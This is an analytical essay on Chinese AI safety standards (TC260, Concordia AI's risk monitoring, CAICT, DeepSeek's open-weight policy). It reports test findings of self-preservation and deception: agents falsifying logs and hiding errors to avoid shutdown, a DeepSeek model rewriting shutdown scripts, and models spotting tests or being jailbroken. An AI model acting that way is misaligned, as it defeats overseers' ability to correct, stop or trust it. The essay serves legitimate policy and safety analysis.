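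Concordia has since joined WG9 too, so its next favourable review of the group's work will come from a member. It announced its membership among its own news in the AI Safety in China issue that covers TC260's agent report. One member among roughly 90 can't have much influence, and Concordia is not among the drafting organisations listed in the 2024 technical document or the final 2025 standard.

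In the agent report, TC260 identified 11 threats to what an agent perceives, plans, remembers and does. It proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first is a general security framework for agents. Another covers testing and evaluating agents, and a test for loss of control could most naturally go there. Whether TC260 will include one is unknown, since the report is mainly about near-term threats.

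The most important proposal in TC260's pipeline may be one that Concordia's newsletters have barely covered. SESEC reports that the CAC has proposed a mandatory national standard on the basic security of agent applications, with the telecoms company China Mobile leading the drafting. It would cover agents on phones, on computers and in the cloud. Its provisions include human intervention in high-risk operations, stored logs, continuous monitoring, automatic blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. The standard would make compulsory something very similar to the circuit breakers and one-click control that Framework 2.0 only recommended.

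The standard was still a proposal in April 2026. Participants objected that "intelligent agent" has no clear definition, that the technology is immature, and that binding rules could come too early and hinder innovation. As SESEC describes it, the standard covers applications, so it would not apply to a model still in training.

There is also a technical difficulty, because a rule that requires logs and a shutdown switch is much less useful if the agent can edit the logs. Researchers at China Mobile and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications tested ten leading models as agents, in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. According to AI Safety in China, agents built on eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors so that they could keep running. The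 drafters could address this by requiring records that the agent can't write to and a shutdown switch outside its permissions.

Human control also appears in TC260's ethics guidelines for AI applications, a practice guide published on 19 May 2026. In an official interpretation of the guidelines, TC260 (2026) lists maintaining human control among the minimum requirements and asks service providers to set up ways of intervening in an emergency. The interpretation also includes a principle on preventing illegal activity and abuse, which doesn't mention weapons. The guidelines are principles, so testers have nothing in them to measure. They still fit the pattern seen in the Standards System, where TC260's plans and guidance repeatedly address loss of control, at least in the mild form of keeping people in charge, but not CBRN misuse.

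### Are these standards mainly about political control?

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argues in a summer 2025 article that Western observers see the words "AI safety" in Chinese documents and wrongly assume a shared concern with catastrophe, when the state's first priority is political control. Colville's main evidence is the national standard on generative AI, which puts violations of socialist core values, including subversion of state power and harm to national unity, at the top of its list of risks. Colville dates the standard to March 2025 and credits it to the CAC, which is slightly off but doesn't affect the argument.

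Colville examined sample questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies had helped to write. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek praised the government's work and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also praised official initiatives. One question to three models is a small test, and the sample questions are a commercial supplement to the standard, but the answers are what one would expect from models trained to meet the standard.

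Much of Concordia's own evidence supports Colville. In 2024 Concordia wrote that most of the technical document was about content security. The standard also requires companies to have twice as many keywords for each risk to core values as for each kind of discrimination, and the refusal test has to cover only these two groups of risks. A model must answer most questions about China's political system and history, so developers have to train it to give acceptable answers rather than refuse. CSET, which translated both versions of the national standard, wrote that the draft was mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

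"Political control" describes only some of that content. The core values group also includes the promotion of terrorism, violence and pornography, which regulators in many countries would want a chatbot to avoid. CSET's examples of objectionable content include bullying and defamation.

The objection is also weaker for TC260's newer work. None of the threats that Concordia picks out from the agent report is about ideology, and neither are the shutdown and intervention rules in the proposed agent standard. Colville wrote before either document existed. The objection is strongest for the standard in force, which companies have to deal with today, while most of the evidence against the objection comes from plans and proposals. Concordia's newsletter focuses on frontier risks, so someone who reads only the newsletter could easily overestimate how much of TC260's work concerns them.

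Colville and Concordia also disagree about how seriously to take companies' promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms signed a set of safety commitments that includes rigorous testing and research on frontier safety. Concordia AI called it the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. Colville replies that ten of the 17 helped draft the national standard, so they probably define "safety" as it does. But a company can censor its chatbot because the law requires it and still worry about biological weapons, so helping to draft censorship rules is weak evidence of its views on those weapons.

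Content control has given China a working inspection system. Companies already filter training data, keep question banks, refresh them monthly and send the test results to a regulator. With a different list of keywords and better classifiers, the same filters could remove material on pathogens or nerve agents, as TC260 recommended in the Framework. Ng's idea of building on registration is therefore practical for CBRN misuse, though the tests would need far stricter pass marks. The inspection system is much less useful against loss of control because it was built to judge text, and an AI system may escape its operators without writing anything prohibited.

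## Concordia's model tests and its recommendations for standards

To extend registration to risks from weapons or loss of control, TC260 would need tests that companies can run and a rule for which results count as failing. Concordia has run such tests since 2025. It has also written a framework with Shanghai AI Lab on how developers should respond to bad results, but neither the tests nor the framework has official standing.

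### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia launched its monitoring platform in November 2025 with results for models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons, the other two categories of CBRN misuse.

Each model gets a Capability Score for how well it does potentially dangerous tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, and a Safety Score for how it behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful requests. The Risk Index reflects both, so a capable model can have a low index if its safeguards are good. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the first results, this was true of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models.

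The highest index of any model rose in all four areas over the previous year:

| Risk area | Rise in highest Risk Index | A result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The top score for exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological risks | 38% | Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols |
| Chemical risks | 17% | Scores for knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose slightly |
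| Loss of control | 50% | 30% of models scored below 50 out of 100 for honesty |

These percentages are changes in an index, not in the chance of a disaster. The summary doesn't give the index's formula, so readers can't tell how many points of safety make up for a point of capability. Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. This suggests that much of the rise came from greater capability.

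Refusal rates varied with the prompts used. On one set of harmful biology prompts, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, but on another set only 15% did. An 80% pass mark for refusals would therefore mean little unless TC260 also specified the prompts.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But it had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. If the new version uses different tests or a different formula, that change could explain some of the rise, and the August figures aren't comparable with the 2025 percentages. A large real increase is also plausible, at least for cyberattacks, where TC260's Framework 3.0 also describes a leap in what attackers can automate.

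### Why only the misuse safeguards improved

One likely reason for the split is that developers know how to make models refuse harmful requests. They can train a model on examples of such requests and add filters to catch any it fails to refuse. But loss of control usually involves no harmful request for a filter to catch, because the model does something unauthorised while carrying out an ordinary task.

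Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examines one model more closely. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the tests, but it agreed on the fee in advance and had no say over the findings. Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being shut down. Guardrails reduced this to 12%, which is still high for something a model should never do. Concordia also found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, so although it sometimes resisted shutdown, it probably couldn't have got very far.

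On misuse, the model could help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. This fits the May finding that developers have made progress on misuse, although much of the protection comes from the guardrails, which people who download the weights don't get.

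### What the tests can't show about real-world harm

A model that beats experts at troubleshooting a protocol can give a would-be attacker useful knowledge, but the attacker also needs materials, equipment and practice. To measure how much the model helps, researchers would have to give comparable groups a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, some with the model and some without. Benchmarks are cheaper and quicker, so Concordia can repeat them for many models, but they only show that lack of knowledge has become a smaller obstacle.

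A reassuring score can also understate the risk. Concordia tested the DeepSeek model through an online interface, so its results don't show what the model would do after someone downloaded it and retrained it to remove its refusals. Attackers with more time than the testers may find better jailbreaks.

Models can often tell when someone is testing them, which further complicates tests for loss of control. Concordia AI saw this frequently in its tests of shutdown resistance and advised caution in interpreting the results. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, in which case 40% is too low. Or it might treat an artificial scenario as a game and do things it wouldn't do in real use, in which case 40% is too high. The figure is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but a poor guide to how often it would occur in a company's data centre.

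### The framework with Shanghai AI Lab

Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. (It is unrelated to TC260's similarly named Framework.) Researchers have used it to assess seven areas of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The last four are all routes to loss of control, which this list covers in more detail than TC260's does.

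For each area, the analysis has three parts. The deployment environment is where the model runs and what it can reach. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a terrorist or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. A model that can design a pathogen is more worrying if it can also order DNA, and less worrying if only a few vetted scientists can use it.

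The results put a model in one of three zones, each with its own response:

- **Green:** the risk is manageable, so the developer deploys the model as usual and keeps monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the model has crossed an early warning line, so the developer strengthens the safeguards and restricts deployment.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as intolerable, so the developer suspends development.

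The yellow lines would be the easiest for TC260 to adopt. They would supply the triggers that the risk warnings in Framework 3.0 lack. They would fit well in the appendix on grading risks if TC260 graded risks by specific capabilities, such as helping a non-expert through the steps of making a toxin, instead of by a system's general level of intelligence.

Tests for biological and chemical misuse could go into the registration self-assessment. Registration comes too late for tests of self-replication and scheming. Those tests would fit better in the proposed standard for testing agents, if developers had to apply that standard during training.

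The red zone is harder, because a recommended standard can't force a company to stop. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law that would let the State Council suspend particular high-risk AI technologies. Without a law like that, the red zone depends on developers choosing to stop.

Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Lab and also chairs WG9, which gives this framework a direct route to TC260. He could presumably put the thresholds on the group's agenda, but WG9's published priorities for 2026 contain no sign that he has.

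### What Concordia recommends

Some of Concordia's public statements on standards are recommendations to TC260, and others are predictions. AI Safety in China predicted that the popularity of the OpenClaw agent would probably speed up work on agent standards, and that WG9 might soon revise the Standards System. Ng said the system allows regulators to add a biological weapons test to registration. She presented this as an option, though she would probably welcome such a test.

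Tse was more direct at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. He argued for the precautionary principle and said there was an "urgent need to broker consensus" on international red lines for AI, according to Concordia AI's transcript. He was addressing governments, and international red lines would come from diplomacy rather than a Chinese standards committee, though TC260 could write a national version first.

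Concordia's framework with Shanghai AI Lab advises developers to set thresholds in advance, test models against them and stop if a model crosses a red threshold. The DeepSeek assessment adds that open-weight models need robust safeguards and continued testing against deliberate attacks. These recommendations would be fairly easy to turn into a standard, but Concordia addressed them to developers, deployers, researchers and policymakers, and did not draft clauses for TC260.

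Tse also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which lists unsolved problems and identifies who is best placed to work on each, including standards bodies. It deliberately proposes no specific solutions, and its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. That is a reasonable way to start when experts disagree, but a standards committee would still need answers to the questions it raises.

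Some outside research supports turning voluntary frameworks into firmer rules. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found a median score of about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%. Many of the commitments were so vague that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had kept them. A standard with fixed tests and thresholds would make this easier to check, even for those who disagree with the thresholds Concordia prefers.

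### CAICT's case for putting loss of control later

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, disagrees with Concordia about urgency. In a November 2025 report, it proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT rates data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority, because they are likely but not very severe. It rates loss of control of artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority, because it would be extremely severe but is unlikely soon and the technology is immature. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

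CAICT's ranking matters to TC260 because one of WG9's vice-chairs comes from CAICT. The ranking is also defensible, since a standards committee has limited time and a standard written for systems that nobody has built could easily test for the wrong things.

But the low near-term likelihood of loss of control is a weak reason to wait if standards take a long time to develop. TC260's rules for generative AI took 21 months to go from a technical document to a national standard in force. If loss of control became likely in 2028, the committee would have to start well before then. A medium-to-low ranking also gives too little weight to severity, since people can recover from a data leak but might not recover from losing control of a very powerful system.

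The evidence on likelihood has also changed. CAICT was writing about artificial general intelligence that becomes self-aware. Concordia tests for much more limited behaviour, such as a model lying about what it has done or tampering with a shutdown script, and current models already do these things in tests. TC260 listed similar behaviour in Framework 3.0, less than a year after CAICT's report. CAICT and Concordia therefore disagree partly because they mean different things by loss of control. Even if CAICT is right that a takeover is unlikely soon, there could still be good reason for it to require a shutdown test now.

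CAICT's point that the testing methods are immature is more convincing, because a pass means little if the model recognised the test. TC260 could first require companies to run the tests and report the results, then set pass marks once the methods improve.

Concordia's editors did not dispute CAICT's ranking. They described these risks as "more speculative" and noted that CAICT still called for preparation. They were more critical of the report's omission of CBRN risks, which they called surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about their importance.

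CAICT already tests models for one kind of dangerous misuse, cyberattacks. It assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-expert testers who asked for code in plain language got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Standards need this kind of evidence, and the method isn't limited to cyberattacks.

In February 2026, eleven weeks after the report, CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added a frontier safety category that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China welcomed this but noted that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the benchmark. The first results covered agents that run on a user's own device. CAICT has therefore accepted that these risks should be tested, but its test schedule still looks much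 like its ranking.

### Would strict rules slow open-weight development?

Open-weight models have become one of China's main strengths in AI. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, and developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that free access to these models may also earn China goodwill abroad. A rule that delayed releases would put some of these benefits at risk.

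China's leaders want both openness and control. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that topped a well-known coding leaderboard within a day. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, Xi Jinping gave a speech the next day urging people to encourage open source. In the same speech he called for monitoring and early warning, which TC260 later echoed. The government has shown little interest in a general slowdown. When American AI leaders proposed one in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026).

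Analysts have expected a change for some time. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported warnings in early July that new rules might be imminent. Webster concluded in August that officials hadn't considered the release of Kimi K3 and similar models an unacceptable risk. In late October, Concordia AI wrote that China's new export controls on AI did not mean the end of open weights.

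The size of the danger depends partly on which models one compares. Concordia's first monitoring results put open-weight and proprietary models roughly level on safety overall. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a later evaluation in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind on safety. These findings are compatible because Concordia compared the whole field, including proprietary models with poor safeguards. For catastrophic risk, the comparison among the most capable models matters more, because those models have the dangerous capabilities.

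Rules also needn't apply equally to every model. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, think open models don't urgently need regulation but that this could change quickly. In a paper that AI Safety in China summarises, they propose a permanent centre to assess such models and three tiers based on a model's capability and how widely it could spread. This system would hardly affect most developers and would mainly burden the few companies with the most capable models, which also bring China the most prestige.

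Concordia mostly answers the worry about speed implicitly. In its DeepSeek assessment, it asks developers to improve safeguards and test more, rather than stop releasing weights. These steps take time, but far less than developers would lose under a ban.

DeepSeek adopted a version of this approach on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company now approves online services and open weights separately and will test every model without guardrails before releasing the weights. DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from version 2.0 of the Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab framework. The company grades each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

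- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures.
- **L2:** it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse it against the red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release the weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee must approve.

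This is a serious policy, and it weakens the claim that safety checks and open weights are incompatible. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and it hasn't committed to publishing its full analyses. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek draws the ethics committee's members from its own teams and invites outside experts when necessary.

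The grades also have a gap on loss of control. They depend on how capable a model is compared with others, which makes sense for misuse because a model gives attackers little new if a stronger one is already available for download. It makes less sense for a model that resists shutdown, because every copy that does so adds to the problem. Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813 had less dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight models in every area it tested. On those results the model would be L1 throughout, and DeepSeek could release it without a red-line analysis even though it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of unguarded cases. TC260 could close this gap by setting a limit on the behaviour itself that applies regardless of how a model compares with others.
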